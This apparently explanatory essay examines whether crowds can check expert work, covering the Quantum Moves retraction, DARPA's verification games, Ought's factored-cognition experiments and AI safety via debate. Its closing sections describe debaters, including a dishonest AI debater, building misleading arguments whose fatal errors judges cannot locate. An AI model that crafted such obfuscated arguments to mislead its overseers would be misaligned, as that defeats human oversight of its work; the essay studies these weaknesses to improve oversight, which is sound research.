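In 2016, researchers at Aarhus University in Denmark reported in Nature that players had beaten computers at a problem in quantum physics. The paper, first released online as *Exploring the Quantum Speed Limit with Computer Games* (2015), soon became a popular example of human intuition outperforming computers. ScienceNordic's *Gamers solve problems faster than a computer* described almost 10,000 players and half a million plays.

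In the game, Quantum Moves, players moved a single atom with optical tweezers, which are focused laser beams that hold an atom. In the level called Bring Home Water, one tweezer holds the atom and the player steers another to fetch it. The atom appears on the screen as liquid that sloshes if the player moves too abruptly. Fidelity, a number between 0 and 1, measures how closely the atom's final state matches the target. The goal was a fidelity of 0.999 in the shortest possible time, because a quantum computer has to move atoms quickly and precisely.

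Players' hands were not steady enough to reach that precision alone, so the researchers used the players' moves as starting points for a computer optimization. An algorithm that began from random starting points did far worse, even after 740 million iterations.

The physicist Dries Sels doubted this, and in *Can math beat gamers in Quantum Moves?* (2017) he described a program that found better solutions than the players did. It divides the available time into 40 steps and allows 128 tweezer positions at each step. Starting from random positions, it picks one step, tries all 128 positions there while leaving the other steps unchanged, and keeps the best. It then does the same for the remaining steps in random order and repeats the whole process until nothing improves. One full pass takes 40 × 128 = 5,120 trials, or a few seconds on a laptop, and many runs finished after about four passes.

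Sels also showed that ordinary mechanics nearly explains the speed limit. Suppose the atom has to travel a distance L in time T, starting and ending at rest. On a simple smooth path, its acceleration peaks at 6L/T². A tweezer of strength A and width σ can pull with a force of at most A/(σ√e), and it drops an atom of mass m if the acceleration requires more force than that. The shortest possible time is therefore √(6mLσ√e/A), or 0.092 to 0.102 in the game's units, which agrees with the numerical results in the Nature paper. Carrying a full glass of water without spilling it is a similar problem, so people who have done that already have a fair idea of how to play.

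Allan Grønlund, a computer scientist also at Aarhus, then repeated the test in *Algorithms Clearly Beat Gamers at Quantum Moves* (2019). He confirmed Sels's result and added two more standard algorithms. One belonged to the same family as the algorithm in the Nature paper, yet it also beat every player. It was therefore unclear why the original version had done so badly.

Grønlund asked the researchers for their code and received it almost half a year later. *Explaining the poor performance of the KASS algorithm implementation* (Grønlund, 2020) traced the failure to one wrong sign in a formula. The error made the program lower the tweezer's power whenever it should have raised it, until the tweezer could no longer hold the atom. The researchers had run the program 1,961 times for about six hours each, or roughly 490 days of computing, and for most of that time it was switching the tweezer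 off. With the sign corrected, the same program beat all the player solutions.

The comparison would have been unfair even without the error, because the researchers had refined the players' solutions with a different algorithm from the one they used on the random starting points. They had also credited players with discovering two strategies, but Grønlund found only one in the players' solutions. A simple graph of the data would have shown this, and another would have shown the tweezer losing power.

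Nature retracted the paper on July 22, 2020, at the researchers' request, according to an editor's note on Science News' *Gamers outperform computer at quantum task*. In ScienceAtHome's *A mistake in numerical codes causes retraction of our Nature paper*, the team admits that it had compared players with a "severely handicapped algorithm". By its account, the corrected program did about as well as players and computer together. The team also concedes that the problem was not computationally hard and that it should have been more open to the possibility of a mistake in its own code.

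In *Crowdsourcing human common sense for quantum control* (Jensen, Gajdacz and colleagues, 2020), the same group rebuilt the game with new code, made better comparisons and tested three problems. Players could now run an optimizer on their own devices, and on two of the problems their estimates of the shortest possible time came within 2% of the best computer results. On the third they were about 7% off, because many had stopped the optimizer too early. Further refining players' starting points on a computer cluster was the only method that gave roughly the best results on all three problems.

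But even here, the players' advantage depended on which algorithm they were compared with. On Bring Home Water, a standard optimizer missed the best strategy when it used random starting points, but found it about 13% of the time when it used players' starting points. Sels's algorithm found the same strategy from random starting points, though it failed on the third problem. Jensen and colleagues also suspect that the standard optimizer would have succeeded with a slightly smarter way of choosing starting points.

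The strength of a claim that a crowd beats machines depends on how good the machine in the comparison is. The Aarhus team needed to test several independently written algorithms, apply the same refinement to both sides and make the code public, but in 2016 it did none of these. A test of crowds in AI oversight would likewise need to give the AI reviewer carefully written instructions and the same material as the crowd. If the AI reviewer does surprisingly badly, the experimenters should check their setup for faults before crediting the crowd.

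### Models trained on the volunteers' answers

Automatic classifiers could soon do much of Galaxy Zoo's basic work. *The AI Cosmologist I* (2025) notes that by 2010 a program could separate smooth galaxies from those with visible features with over 90% accuracy. In the paper, a system of AI agents uses Galaxy Zoo's labels for a harder task, predicting how volunteers' votes divide among 37 possible answers. Astronomers also use Zoobot, a classifier trained on Galaxy Zoo votes. *The Galaxy Zoo Catalogs for the Galaxy And Mass Assembly (GAMA) Survey* (2024) found that Zoobot's predictions agreed very well with new volunteer votes on most features, and attributed a remaining difference over faint details mostly to image depth.

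The division of labor has changed in EyeWire's successor, Eyewire II, where deep learning traces the neurons and people correct mistakes such as two cells joined together or a missing branch. Ströh, Ebert and colleagues (2026) report in *Eyewire II* that people proofread more than 25,000 cells in 12 months. The typical bipolar cell, a small and simple type, needed no corrections and took two minutes to check, whereas the typical ganglion cell needed 41 corrections and took 39 minutes. Only 11 of the 111 proofreaders were volunteers; 28 were researchers and 72 were trained, paid specialists.

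Borderlands Science may go the same way. Its researchers have trained AI agents to imitate players' strategies, and found that a learning algorithm did better with human solutions mixed in. *Playing the Data* (2025) proposes training and testing AI models on the answers from Borderlands Science and Project Discovery, which together have involved millions of people.

These projects were easy to automate for some of the same reasons they suited a crowd. People could do the work with ordinary eyesight and pattern matching after a short tutorial, and dozens of other answers could make up for a careless one. The projects therefore produced large, fairly consistent sets of labels, which are good for training models. If a labeling game for AI outputs worked equally well, its organizers would probably train a model on the answers and need far fewer players within a few years.

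People would still have to handle the cases that the model gets wrong, and Eyewire II has a procedure for finding some of them. Experts label some cells by type, and a classifier learns from those labels. It then predicts the type of every cell, including the ones the experts labeled. An expert rechecks the cells where the prediction differs from the label. This saves a lot of time, but it can't reveal a mistake that the classifier has learned from the experts.

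## Did playing games help prove software correct?

Formal verification means writing a machine-checkable mathematical proof that a program has a stated property, such as never running a command that an attacker typed in. From 2013 to 2015, the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) tried to spread this work among the public through online games, in a project called Crowd Sourced Formal Verification. The project is the closest precedent for oversight games because players helped check complicated work that others had produced and few experts had time to check.

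*Lessons Learned in Game Development for Crowdsourced Software Formal Verification* (Dean, Guarino and colleagues, 2015), a paper by the teams that built the games, illustrates the shortage of experts with seL4, a small operating system core of about 9,000 lines. Proving it correct took 11 person-years, plus nine more to develop the tools. At 11 person-years per 9,000 lines, proving the 8.9 million lines Linux had in early 2008 would take about 11,000 person-years, or nearly three years of work by all of the world's estimated 4,000 experts. Linux grew by another 4.5 million lines in about that time.

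Five teams each built a game for the public launch in December 2013 and a second one for May 2015. *Crowd Sourced Formal Verification* (2016) is the final report from Charles River Analytics, which ran the shared website, Verigames, until the end of November 2015.

| First game | Second game | What players supplied |
|---|---|---|
| Flow Jam | Paradox | Labels for a program's variables |
| StormBound | Monster Proof | Facts that hold at particular points in a program |
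| Ghost Map | Ghost Map: Hyperspace | Choices that help a solver rule out suspicious paths through a program |
| CircuitBot | Dynamakr | A map of which memory locations can hold the addresses of others |
| Xylem | Binary Fission | Facts about loops, and later conditions under which a function works correctly |

### How a Java program becomes a puzzle

The University of Washington's *Verification Games* (2016) describes how the team behind Flow Jam and Paradox converted Java programs. Suppose the team wants to show that a program never passes a user's text to the operating system as a command without first making it safe. Experts begin by labeling the library routines the program uses. For example, they label a routine that runs operating system commands as requiring trusted data, and one that reads a user's input as returning untrusted data.

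The program's own variables don't have labels yet, and the puzzle is to find labels that fit together. Software goes through the code and turns each statement into a constraint. The statement x = y copies y into x, so x can be "trusted" only if y is too. Each label then becomes a variable that is either true or false. The team gives this tiny example of the result:

¬x0 ∧ (¬x0 ∨ x1)

The symbols ¬, ∧ and ∨ mean "not", "and" and "or". The formula contains two constraints: x0 must be false, and either x0 must be false or x1 must be true. If x0 is true and x1 is false, both constraints fail, and changing x0 to false repairs both. If "true" stands for "trusted", the formula could describe a program that stores a user's text in x0 and elsewhere copies x1 into x0. The only consistent solution is to label x0 untrusted.

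A Paradox level shows such a formula as a network. The variables are light or dark blue dots, connected to the constraints they appear in, and the game marks each unsatisfied constraint as a conflict. Players try to leave as few conflicts as possible, a task that computer scientists call maximum satisfiability. Automatic solvers handle small networks quickly, so the game gives players only large ones. A player selects a region with a "paintbrush", then either sets all its variables to the same value or runs one of two solving algorithms on it. The skill is mostly in deciding where to run the solver and in what order.

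Once a level has no conflicts left, software writes the labels back into the Java code as annotations. A type checker then tests whether all the labels in the program are consistent. If it finds no errors, the program has the property. Any conflicts that players couldn't remove point an expert to possible vulnerabilities. A careless or dishonest player can waste time but can't produce a false proof, because the type checker would reject it. The type checker tests players' solutions as laboratory experiments do for Foldit, but much faster.

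### How much expert time the players saved

The team first tried its method on Hadoop-common, about 100,000 lines of a widely used program for processing large amounts of data. The researchers proved by hand that this code was safe from the kind of attack described above, and found five places where a safety check was missing. They proved two other properties without the game, one of them fully automatically. Players contributed only to a fourth proof, which came after the team had corrected many bugs. That proof showed that the whole process worked, from program to game to verified proof, but it covered the same property the team had already proved by hand.

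The team also measured how much time the game could save an expert. Two developers each added annotations to the same program until the type checker accepted it. The one who started from plain code took 45 minutes, including 38 of manual work, while the one who started from the players' results took four minutes, including one of manual work. The players' 23 annotations were all correct, so the second developer only had to confirm them. The program was Hadoop according to Dean and colleagues, but according to the University of Washington's later final report, which describes the test in more detail, it was Nexus, a 46,224-line program for storing software components. The property being checked was that Nexus contained no built-in passwords or keys.

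Each condition had one developer, so some of the difference could come from skill. The timings also leave out the players' hours, the computer time needed to generate the levels, and the labeling of the libraries, which both methods required. The test is reasonable evidence that a crowd's answers can save an expert time, but it can't show whether the whole process took less time.

It is also unclear whether the team needed players. Its software could send the same constraints to an automatic solver, and in the final report the team left a comparison of the two to future research. The Quantum Moves retraction showed that such a comparison can overturn a claim about human intuition.

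### Many true answers, few useful ones

The game StormBound displayed the values of a program's variables, recorded while the program ran, as patterns of magical energy. A player might notice that a number passed to a function was always related to the size of an array. The game turned this observation into an assertion, a statement about the program that verification software could try to use in a proof.

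Of the 10,650 people who tried the game, 7,264 came in the first three weeks, and only 2,048 (19%) finished the sixth tutorial, after which their play began to count. Players produced 142,711 valid assertions in about 2,919 hours and gave at least one answer on two-thirds of the levels.

Existing tools could do about 19% of the verification work without human help. Better tools developed during the project did another 15%, and the players' assertions added a further 15%, for a total of about 49%. But these percentages count properties that the tools verified in isolation, and a proof about the whole program would also have to show that the pieces fit together.

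Much of the players' effort was wasted, and Dean and colleagues compare the process to "shooting mosquitos with a shotgun". Players covered about 103 lines of code per hour of play, but verification advanced by only 15.4 lines per hour. Many assertions were true but didn't help prove anything, and finding out which ones were useful could take days, which was too long to delay awarding points. The designers had worried that players would cheat or interfere with others, but they saw none of this. However, some players scored very highly with useless answers because the game gave them positive feedback.

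An oversight game that rewarded every true remark about an AI's output would have the same problem. Players could earn points by listing correct but harmless details, and an expert would have to search the list for anything important.

### Ghost Map and its best players

Ghost Map dealt with false alarms. Its software mapped every route a program's instructions might take and looked for routes on which something bad happened. The map left out the variables' values, so many of these routes could never occur. Raytheon BBN's *Proof by Games* (2016), the team's final report, explains this with a program that must never turn on a microwave after putting a fork in it. The program sets a counter c to 0 and repeats a loop as long as c is below 1. On each pass, it turns on the microwave if c is above 1 and otherwise puts in the fork. It then adds 1 to c.

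On the map, a dangerous route goes through the loop twice, putting in the fork on the first pass and turning on the microwave on the second. If c′ is the counter's value after the first pass, that route requires all of the following:

c = 0, c < 1, c ≤ 1, c′ = c + 1, c′ < 1, c′ > 1

No number is both below and above 1, so the program can never take this route. An automatic solver can find the contradiction if someone gives it the right stretch of the route. A stretch that is too short may leave out the conflicting facts, and one that is too long may be more than the solver can handle. Players chose the stretch, and whenever the solver found a contradiction, the software removed the impossible step from the map.

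Thousands of people played the two versions of the game and generated 2,592 proof artifacts, all for fairly small programs. The team had aimed to apply its system to the Linux kernel and BIND, widely used software that looks up internet addresses. It could not do so for either because its verification tools didn't cover enough of C's features or scale to programs of that size, and more players would not have solved either problem.

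Most people also found the game too hard. In tests with psychology graduate students and members of the public, a small fraction understood the main ideas and succeeded, but most were frustrated. In response, the developers removed a diagram of the vulnerability from the second version, then learned that their best players had no trouble with such diagrams. Raytheon BBN concluded that "casual players simply don't stand a chance" and that a small, motivated fraction of the crowd, whom it calls gurus, would provide the vast majority of useful output. It therefore recommends designing for gurus.

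Charles River Analytics took part in the same meetings with top players and came to a different conclusion. It found no strategy that anyone could teach or automate, and some of the habits it observed didn't help. In its view, these players succeeded because they enjoyed the game enough to spend a lot of time on it. Each of the two meetings had only one top player, so there is little evidence for either account. The difference matters for oversight because a project can try to attract people with more time, but if success depends on rare talent, it needs a way to find people who have it.

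### Paid workers did more than players

Near the end of the project, three of the teams offered their puzzles on Amazon Mechanical Turk. Raytheon BBN removed the story and combat from Ghost Map: Hyperspace and paid workers one cent for completing the long tutorial and $1 for each real level. To the team's surprise, workers finished every posted level in less than a day, while weeks sometimes passed without a proof on the public website.

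The University of Washington gave paid workers and unpaid players identical Paradox levels. Workers earned ten cents per level, plus 25 cents for every five minutes in which they kept raising the score, up to $1.25. The unpaid players tended to reach their best scores sooner within a session, but each group achieved about half of the top scores. About the same share of each group was willing to let the score fall for a while in search of a better solution, though the researchers had expected paid workers to be less willing. The main difference was that paid workers returned 10 to 20 solutions for a level within 48 hours, while the website took a few weeks to collect as many from unpaid players.

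Kestrel Technology's *CIRCUITBOT* (2016) compares free and paid versions of a game on part of BIND. Before anyone played, the company's verification software had proved 2,726 of 60,472 safety conditions. It proved another 868 with the help of Dynamakr's unpaid players, and another 6,413 with the help of paid workers. Much of the gap reflects the amount of work, since the paid workers spent about 191 hours on the task and the unpaid players about 40. Kestrel also calls these interim results "not completely trustworthy", because neither group had played long enough for the map of memory addresses to stop changing.

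The low prices depended on very low pay. Kestrel's workers who produced anything spent a median of about 36 minutes on a $1 task, which comes to roughly $1.60 an hour. At the $12 an hour that Sauermann and Franzoni used for volunteers, the same task would cost more than $7. That could still be much cheaper than an expert, but the savings would be smaller than the reports suggest.

Other incentives were less effective. A two-week contest offered recognition and an online meeting with the developers as prizes. It brought people to the website, but only one player made progress in Ghost Map: Hyperspace during that time, and only two did in Dynamakr. Charles River Analytics recommends that future projects start with paid work, because it is quicker to set up, and add a game later if they want people to contribute for years without pay.

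Kestrel also ran the same kind of puzzle through Arcweaver, a program that needed no people, and rated its results above those of the games. On one part of BIND, Arcweaver allowed the verification software to prove 13,832 more conditions for about $35 of computing. The paid workers' 6,413 conditions cost about $211, but they came from a different part of BIND and a more detailed level of analysis, so the two costs aren't directly comparable. Kestrel nevertheless believes that people have an important role in verification.

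### Binary Fission against an automatic classifier

Binary Fission provides the best evidence that players contributed something an automatic method had missed. Players looked for preconditions, conditions on a function's inputs that guarantee the program will behave correctly. For a function that divides one number by another, a good precondition is that the second number isn't zero.

In *Crowdsourcing Program Preconditions via a Classification Game*, Fava, Shapiro and colleagues describe how the game turned this search into sorting. The researchers ran a program many times and recorded the inputs to each function. Each set of inputs became a blue or gold ball, depending on whether the program then worked properly or failed. Players separated the colors with filters, each of which split a group of balls by a simple condition, such as whether one variable was larger than another. They could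 split the balls up to five times in a row. If they isolated a group that came only from successful runs, the filters that led to it formed a candidate precondition. A model checker then searched for inputs that met this precondition but still made the program fail.

The researchers used TCAS, a 173-line program that warns pilots of possible collisions. Almost 1,000 players submitted about 3,000 solutions for seven of its functions, which yielded 3,108 candidate preconditions. Only 191 of these, about 6%, passed the model checker, but they included at least one valid precondition for six of the seven functions. DTInv, an automatic classifier that worked from the same recorded cases, found no valid preconditions.

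The players' preconditions were correct but often narrow. For five functions, they covered between 20% and 54% of the good cases that the researchers had held back for testing. The players found six valid preconditions for another function, but these covered none of its 185 test cases.

It is unclear how much of the players' advantage over DTInv came from human judgment. DTInv built long rules full of exact numerical limits, which matched the recorded cases perfectly but failed on new ones. Binary Fission prevented this by allowing only five splits, and its filters came from another program, Daikon, which proposed more general conditions. The researchers also gave the same filters and limit to a simple automatic method, which did poorly. But that method chose its splits by a standard measure of how mixed the groups were, while the game's scoring rewarded players for isolating pure groups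 early. An automatic search that used the game's scoring would be a fairer comparison. Fava and colleagues also point out that TCAS has no loops or pointers, and that the filters and examples the game needs would be harder to produce for more complex programs.

### Levels that nobody designed

Game designers usually make levels steadily harder, but the levels in these games came from existing code. Nobody knew how hard a level was until someone had solved it, because even a small one could be impossible and a huge one might need only a single move. So players went straight from easy tutorial examples to problems of any difficulty. Longer tutorials prepared them better, but people who had come to help with science resented having to practice for 30 to 60 minutes first.

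Real code also made duller puzzles. Some levels had enormous sections that didn't affect the solution, and others kept repeating the same structure. In a survey of Flow Jam players, invented levels received an average preference rating of 65% and real ones 30%, although the developers admit that the comparison was not rigorous. They later removed irrelevant parts and had the computer solve the easy parts, which spared players some tedium but left them with the hardest problems. Dean and colleagues add that heavy automation can make players wonder whether the computer is doing all the work and why they should bother.

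Several teams tried to attract a wide audience by hiding the mathematics. StormBound's magical vocabulary annoyed players who wanted to know what they were looking at. Xylem disguised facts about loops as the growth of plants on an island. Casual players still disliked the mathematics, and those who enjoyed it wanted better mathematical tools. Over nine months, Xylem's top 20 players submitted 1,754 solutions. For the second round, the teams mostly looked for people who were already interested in the science.

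Monster Proof showed its mathematics openly and told players at once whether they had solved a level, which removed much of the uncertainty about which answers were useful. For example, a player who already knew that b is less than c might have to prove that a is less than c. Showing that a is less than b would complete the proof.

Players could also declare a level unsolvable and bet on that claim. If another player later solved the level, that player won the bet. If three players declared the same level unsolvable, the game rewarded them and set the level aside for an expert. An unsolvable level may mean that the code can't be verified, so these reports could be more valuable than another solved puzzle. Dean and colleagues described the rule before they had results from it. The bet discourages careless claims only if another player is likely to try the level and solve it. If a level is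 solvable but very hard, three honest players could all declare it unsolvable and send it to an expert unnecessarily.

Oversight games could use a similar rule for claims that an AI's work contains no error, but it would be riskier because three people can read an AI's argument and all miss its flaw. Someone who solves a Monster Proof level has a proof that settles the bet.

Raytheon BBN identifies a more basic problem with dividing this kind of work. A vulnerability may come from the interaction of distant parts of a program. If a level covers only a small part, players can find only local faults, which automatic tools can usually find too. If it covers enough of the program to reveal the interaction, it becomes too large and cumbersome for most players. The team also wanted to conceal what the code meant, but the information players needed to solve a puzzle could reveal it. Companies that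 want outsiders to check confidential AI work would face the same conflict.

### When AI writes the proof

Verification games needed people mainly to search for labels, assertions or preconditions that a machine could then test. AI systems can take over this search. Nobody has to trust them, just as nobody had to trust the players, because an annotation that passes the type checker is equally good whether a volunteer, a paid worker or an AI wrote it.

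AI systems now write many machine-checked proofs, as OpenAI's 2026 mathematics releases show. Lean can also express and prove properties of programs, so the same ability is useful for software.

However, OpenAI's releases contain proofs of mathematical theorems, and they don't show how well AI would do on a program like BIND. A proof about BIND has to account for pointers, memory and interactions across a large body of existing code. Kestrel's solver also ran out of memory when analyzing BIND in full detail, and a better proof writer would not remove every such limit. But anyone building a new verification game would have to show that its players find something current AI systems and solvers miss, and in 2015 the teams had barely begun to make such comparisons.

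Even in the DARPA project, experts had to decide what to prove. They chose the security property and labeled the libraries before any game level existed. Neither the players nor the type checker could check whether those choices matched what users needed.

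## Can a judgment that needs an expert be cut into pieces that do not?

In the verification games, one program cut the code into levels, and a type checker tested whether the players' answers fit together. No comparable software exists for a policy report or a long argument in ordinary language. To give such work to a crowd, someone has to decide where to cut it and how to combine the answers.

Decomposition means splitting a task into pieces that people can do without seeing the whole. Companies divide work all the time, but their employees usually know what the company is making. Ought (2018), a nonprofit research organization, set out to test the stronger hypothesis that people who each see only a small piece of a problem can together match someone who sees all of it. It called this idea factored cognition. Under the strict form of this hypothesis, a person could solve a piece of a hard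 physics problem without knowing that the problem was about physics.

If the hypothesis is true, a crowd could oversee work that none of its members understands. Ought also expected AI systems to take over the pieces one by one, which would leave a chain of small steps that people could still inspect.

### Editing in three stages

Crowdsourcing researchers had already divided up some skilled work. In 2010, Michael Bernstein and colleagues presented Soylent, a Microsoft Word add-in that sent paragraphs to workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk for shortening and proofreading. They estimated that about 30% of the open-ended work they received was poor. Some workers made the smallest change that would earn the payment, and others rewrote far more than they were asked to.

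Find-Fix-Verify splits editing into three stages and gives each to different people. In the Find stage, workers mark passages that need attention, and the software keeps those that several people marked independently. In the Fix stage, other workers each propose a rewrite of one of these passages. In the Verify stage, a third group votes to remove bad rewrites. A lazy worker in the Fix stage can't choose the easiest error in the paragraph, because someone else has already chosen the passage. In a test on texts with 49 errors, the workers caught 33 and Microsoft Word's grammar checker caught 15.

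Find-Fix-Verify suits errors that are visible within a paragraph. It can miss a contradiction between page 3 and page 40 of a document, because there may be no worker who sees both pages. The method also works because the steps of proofreading are the same for every text, so the designers could set them in advance.

Other work is harder to plan. In *No Workflow Can Ever Be Enough* (2017), Daniela Retelny, Bernstein and Melissa Valentine followed 22 workers in six online teams building web applications. Each team had a workflow, a plan that set out the tasks and who would pass what to whom. The plans helped people coordinate but often kept workers from changing course when they learned something new. The researchers argue that every sufficiently complex goal requires such changes, so fixed workflows may never be able to handle complex work.

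Reviewing an AI's argument is often more like web development than proofreading, because the steps can't all be planned in advance. A reviewer who notices an odd number will want to look something up, but a fixed workflow only lets them answer the question on the screen.

### Ten minutes per programmer

In *Solving math problems by relay*, Goldhaber and Evans describe how 103 volunteer programmers tried to solve mathematical puzzles in relay from September to November 2018. Each person worked for ten minutes in a shared document and code editor, then handed both to someone who had not seen the earlier work. A website could confirm the final answer. The organizers expected one player working alone to need 20 to 90 minutes per problem.

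The volunteers worked for a total of 48 hours, started 40 problems and solved four. One player remembers opening ten pages of notes with no clear next step, and sometimes needing the full ten minutes just to read. This player made the most progress when an earlier participant had left a self-contained job, such as writing a fast test for whether a number is prime.

The longest chain had 41 people. They made a lot of progress, but one wrong line of code remained at the end. Finding it required understanding both the problem and the program, and nobody had time to learn both. An overseer looking for an error in an AI's work could easily face the same difficulty.

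The experiment is weak evidence against factored cognition in general. It had no control group, 15 of the 40 problems had chains of five people or fewer, and players had little chance to get better at dividing the work. But the relay was easier in one respect than a strict test of the hypothesis would be, because every player could read the whole problem.

### Judges who never saw the review

Ought first asked participants to break a question into smaller ones, delegate them and combine the answers. In March 2019 it switched to breaking up the evaluation of finished answers. Ought's *What we do and why* (2019) gives several reasons, including that dividing any interesting task produced extremely large trees of subtasks. Checking an answer is also often easier than finding one, as with a Sudoku. The change brought the experiments closer to AI oversight, where the AI has already supplied an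 answer.

In the new experiments, a judge had to decide what a music reviewer thought of an album, but could read no more than 650 characters. Two experts who had read the whole review offered different answers, and one of them was trying to trick the judge. Neither could lie about a quotation's wording or where it came from. The judge could ask up to six questions. Each question started a new contest, in which another judge had to choose between the two experts' replies. That judge could ask questions too, and the process continued until a judge could choose without asking any.

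Ought had set this up as a game, hoping that players with clear rules and feedback would discover good ways to question the experts. Players found some tactics, but many worked only under those particular rules or for music reviews. Ought concluded that a few people, preferably with some background in probability and logic, would have to concentrate on the problem, and its own employees took over the search for strategies.

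Foldit players discovered a general method, Blue Fuse, through play, and they could see at once whether a recipe improved the score. In Ought's game, by contrast, a judge who asked a good question might have to wait for a whole tree of other contests to finish. In the most extreme case, 22 people worked on 195 assignments over more than two months, and the question at the top of the tree still had no answer. Ought then introduced a version in which the two experts agreed to explore only one path through the tree and conceded the rest.

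Ought (2020) then ran a simpler experiment, with at most two levels of argument. An expert read a film review by Roger Ebert and wrote a claim about it. The claim could be true or false, as long as the expert was at least 90% sure which. Whether it was true or false, the expert then defended it with subclaims and short quotations. A second expert added quotations that undermined the argument.

Each judge saw only one step. Some judged how likely a subclaim was given the quotations, and others judged how likely the main claim was if all the subclaims were true. At least four people judged each step, and the system accepted a claim only if every step looked valid.

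The analysis covered 24 true and 25 false claims, with 2,722 judgments in all. People who saw a claim without any argument did no better than chance. With two levels of argument and the most favorable rule for combining judgments, the system accepted 10 of the true claims and one of the false ones. But Ought picked that rule after seeing the results, and the rule relied on roughly the lowest judgment at each step. Under a less extreme rule, the system accepted nine false claims and rejected 12 true ones. It judged 28 of the 49 claims correctly, compared with the 25 it would have gotten right by rejecting every claim.

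In eight of the nine cases where the system accepted a false claim, judges had failed to notice that key evidence was missing. One such claim was that a reviewer was glad a film's political message had spread around the world despite a ban in China. According to the subclaims, the reviewer emphasized the film's politics and was excited that the film was spreading. In fact, the reviewer was glad that the film's artistic view of history was spreading. The second expert couldn't point this out, because rebuttals had to be quotations and no quotation stated what was missing.

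Some of these problems have practical remedies, such as letting the second expert explain an objection. Ought wanted to try deeper trees, but had not shown that they would help. The experiment's clearest lesson for oversight is that people who see a neat argument tend not to ask what it leaves out. Even when a claim was false, the judges on average usually thought a step was more likely to be valid than not.

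By August 2022, Ought was concentrating on Elicit, a research assistant built on language models. Ought explained in a public question-and-answer session that failed experiments had been hard to interpret, because a failure could mean that decomposition didn't work or only that the researchers had chosen an unsuitable task. Elicit gave them real tasks to work on.

Ought said such a tool could, for example, break up the question of whether a medical study was double-blind. The smaller questions include whether the participants knew who was receiving a placebo and whether a given paragraph mentions a placebo. As in proofreading, the designers know in advance what the parts are.

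### Summaries of summaries

In 2021, Jeff Wu and colleagues at OpenAI tried decomposition in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*. They used a version of GPT-3, a language model that could process only a small part of a novel at once. It summarized short passages, then groups of those summaries, and so on until it had one summary of the whole book. People trained it by writing and comparing summaries of single pieces, so they could give feedback without reading the book.

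To test the method, the researchers asked people who had read the whole book to rate the final summaries on a seven-point scale. About 5% of the summaries scored six, roughly the average for summaries written by people, and about 15% scored five. Many read like lists of events. The method is prone to this because a model that summarizes chapter 2 by itself lacks the information needed to pick out the details that will matter in the last chapter.

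Later language models can read an entire book in one pass, so it no longer has to be divided to fit. People still have limited time to read, so the question of how to supervise long work remains. In 2022, William Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI trained models to write critiques of summaries, which helped people find flaws they would otherwise have missed. A critique can direct a person to the important part of a text, while a fixed division treats every part alike.

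### A report of 50 claims

Suppose an AI system writes a report for a town council about whether to lower the speed limit on main roads, with 50 factual claims and a source for each. An organizer shows each participant one claim and the passage it cites, and asks, "Does this passage support this claim?" Participants don't need to know anything about traffic engineering to answer. With three people per claim and two minutes per answer, the check takes 150 judgments, or five hours of work.

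| Error | Example | Would this check reveal it? |
|---|---|---|
| Missing support | The cited passage doesn't mention accidents | Yes |
| Wrong number | The source gives a 12% fall and the report gives 21% | Yes |
| Overstatement | The source describes a possible effect and the report calls it certain | Usually, if the participant reads carefully |
| Poor source | The passage supports the sentence, but its author later withdrew it | No |
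| Omission | The report leaves out two larger studies that found no benefit | No |
| Misleading selection | The comparison starts in a year with unusually many accidents | No |
| Wrong inference | The report draws a false conclusion from two true claims | No |

A wrong inference could get through because each participant sees only one claim. Suppose claim 12 is that accidents on Mill Road fell by 20% after the limit changed, and claim 13 is that the number of cars there fell by 20% over the same period. Both are true, and their sources support them. The report concludes that the new limit made each journey safer, but the number of accidents per car hasn't changed. An untrained participant who saw both claims could notice this.

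The organizer could add a question about whether claims 12 and 13 support the conclusion. This works if the report makes clear which claims each conclusion depends on. Otherwise, participants might have to check every pair of claims for conflicts. Fifty claims make 50 × 49 / 2 = 1,225 pairs, and participants can only find some errors by comparing three or more claims at once.

Finding omissions is a separate job. Some participants could search for relevant studies that the report left out, and others could check whether each study contradicts the report. This turns part of the judgment into a search, which crowds have handled well. But failing to find a missing study is only weak evidence that none exists. Participants may also need some knowledge of traffic research to recognize that a study is relevant.

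To catch the misleading selection, someone has to think to ask how the comparison would look from another starting year. A traffic engineer would probably ask that immediately. The organizer can write such questions into the task for everyone else, but then much of the expert work goes into preparing the questions. This is worthwhile if the same questions apply to hundreds of reports, but much less so if every report needs its own.

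### Following one disputed branch

Checking every piece also takes a lot of labor. Debate, which Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed in *AI safety via debate* (2018), is one way to reduce that labor.

For the speed-limit report, one AI would defend the report and the other would attack the claim it considered weakest. If they disagreed about the cited study, they would narrow the dispute to a single passage, and the judge would read only that. The attacker wins by exposing an error, so it has a reason to pick the worst claim, and the judge can leave the other 49 unread. The judge can skip even more of a larger argument. If each of the 50 claims depends on ten smaller claims, and each of those on ten more, the bottom level has 5,000 claims, but a judge who follows the dispute down one path reads only one claim on each of the three levels.

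Such a shortcut may be unavoidable for advanced AI. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that an AI may reach an answer by a short computation whose human-readable version is too long for the AI to write out. A debate could use the short version to find the parts of the long one that people need to see.

*Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) measures how little a judge could get away with reading. It defines debate query complexity as the smallest number of bits (single zeros or ones) that a judge must read from the debate to reach the correct yes-or-no answer. For problems that debate can decide efficiently, this number grows only with the logarithm of the problem's size. If a circuit of s simple steps can compute the answer, the judge needs at most

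log₂ s + 3

bits. One way to see where this comes from is to imagine that the first debater writes down the result of every step, and each step combines two earlier values into a new one. If the final answer is wrong, at least one step doesn't follow from its inputs. The second debater names that step, which takes log₂ s bits. The judge then reads three more bits, the step's two inputs and its result, and checks whether they match. A computation with a million steps requires about 23 bits, and one with a billion steps requires about 33.

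It would be hard to prove that some problems need many more bits. According to *Debate is efficient with your time*, a proof that an efficiently solvable problem needs more than log₂ n + 6 bits, where n is the length of the input, would also improve on the best known lower bound on circuit size, about 5n. Researchers have struggled with such bounds for decades.

But checking 23 bits may still be hard for a volunteer, because a single yes-or-no answer may depend on a difficult passage. The theory counts how much the judge reads and assumes that the judge never misreads it. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) found that people judging whole debates still make many mistakes. The calculation also assumes that the second debater can find the wrong step.

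### When nobody can find the error

That last assumption is the weak point. In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano describe experiments in which people debated physics questions in front of human judges. A dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal error that neither side could locate. They call this the obfuscated arguments problem.

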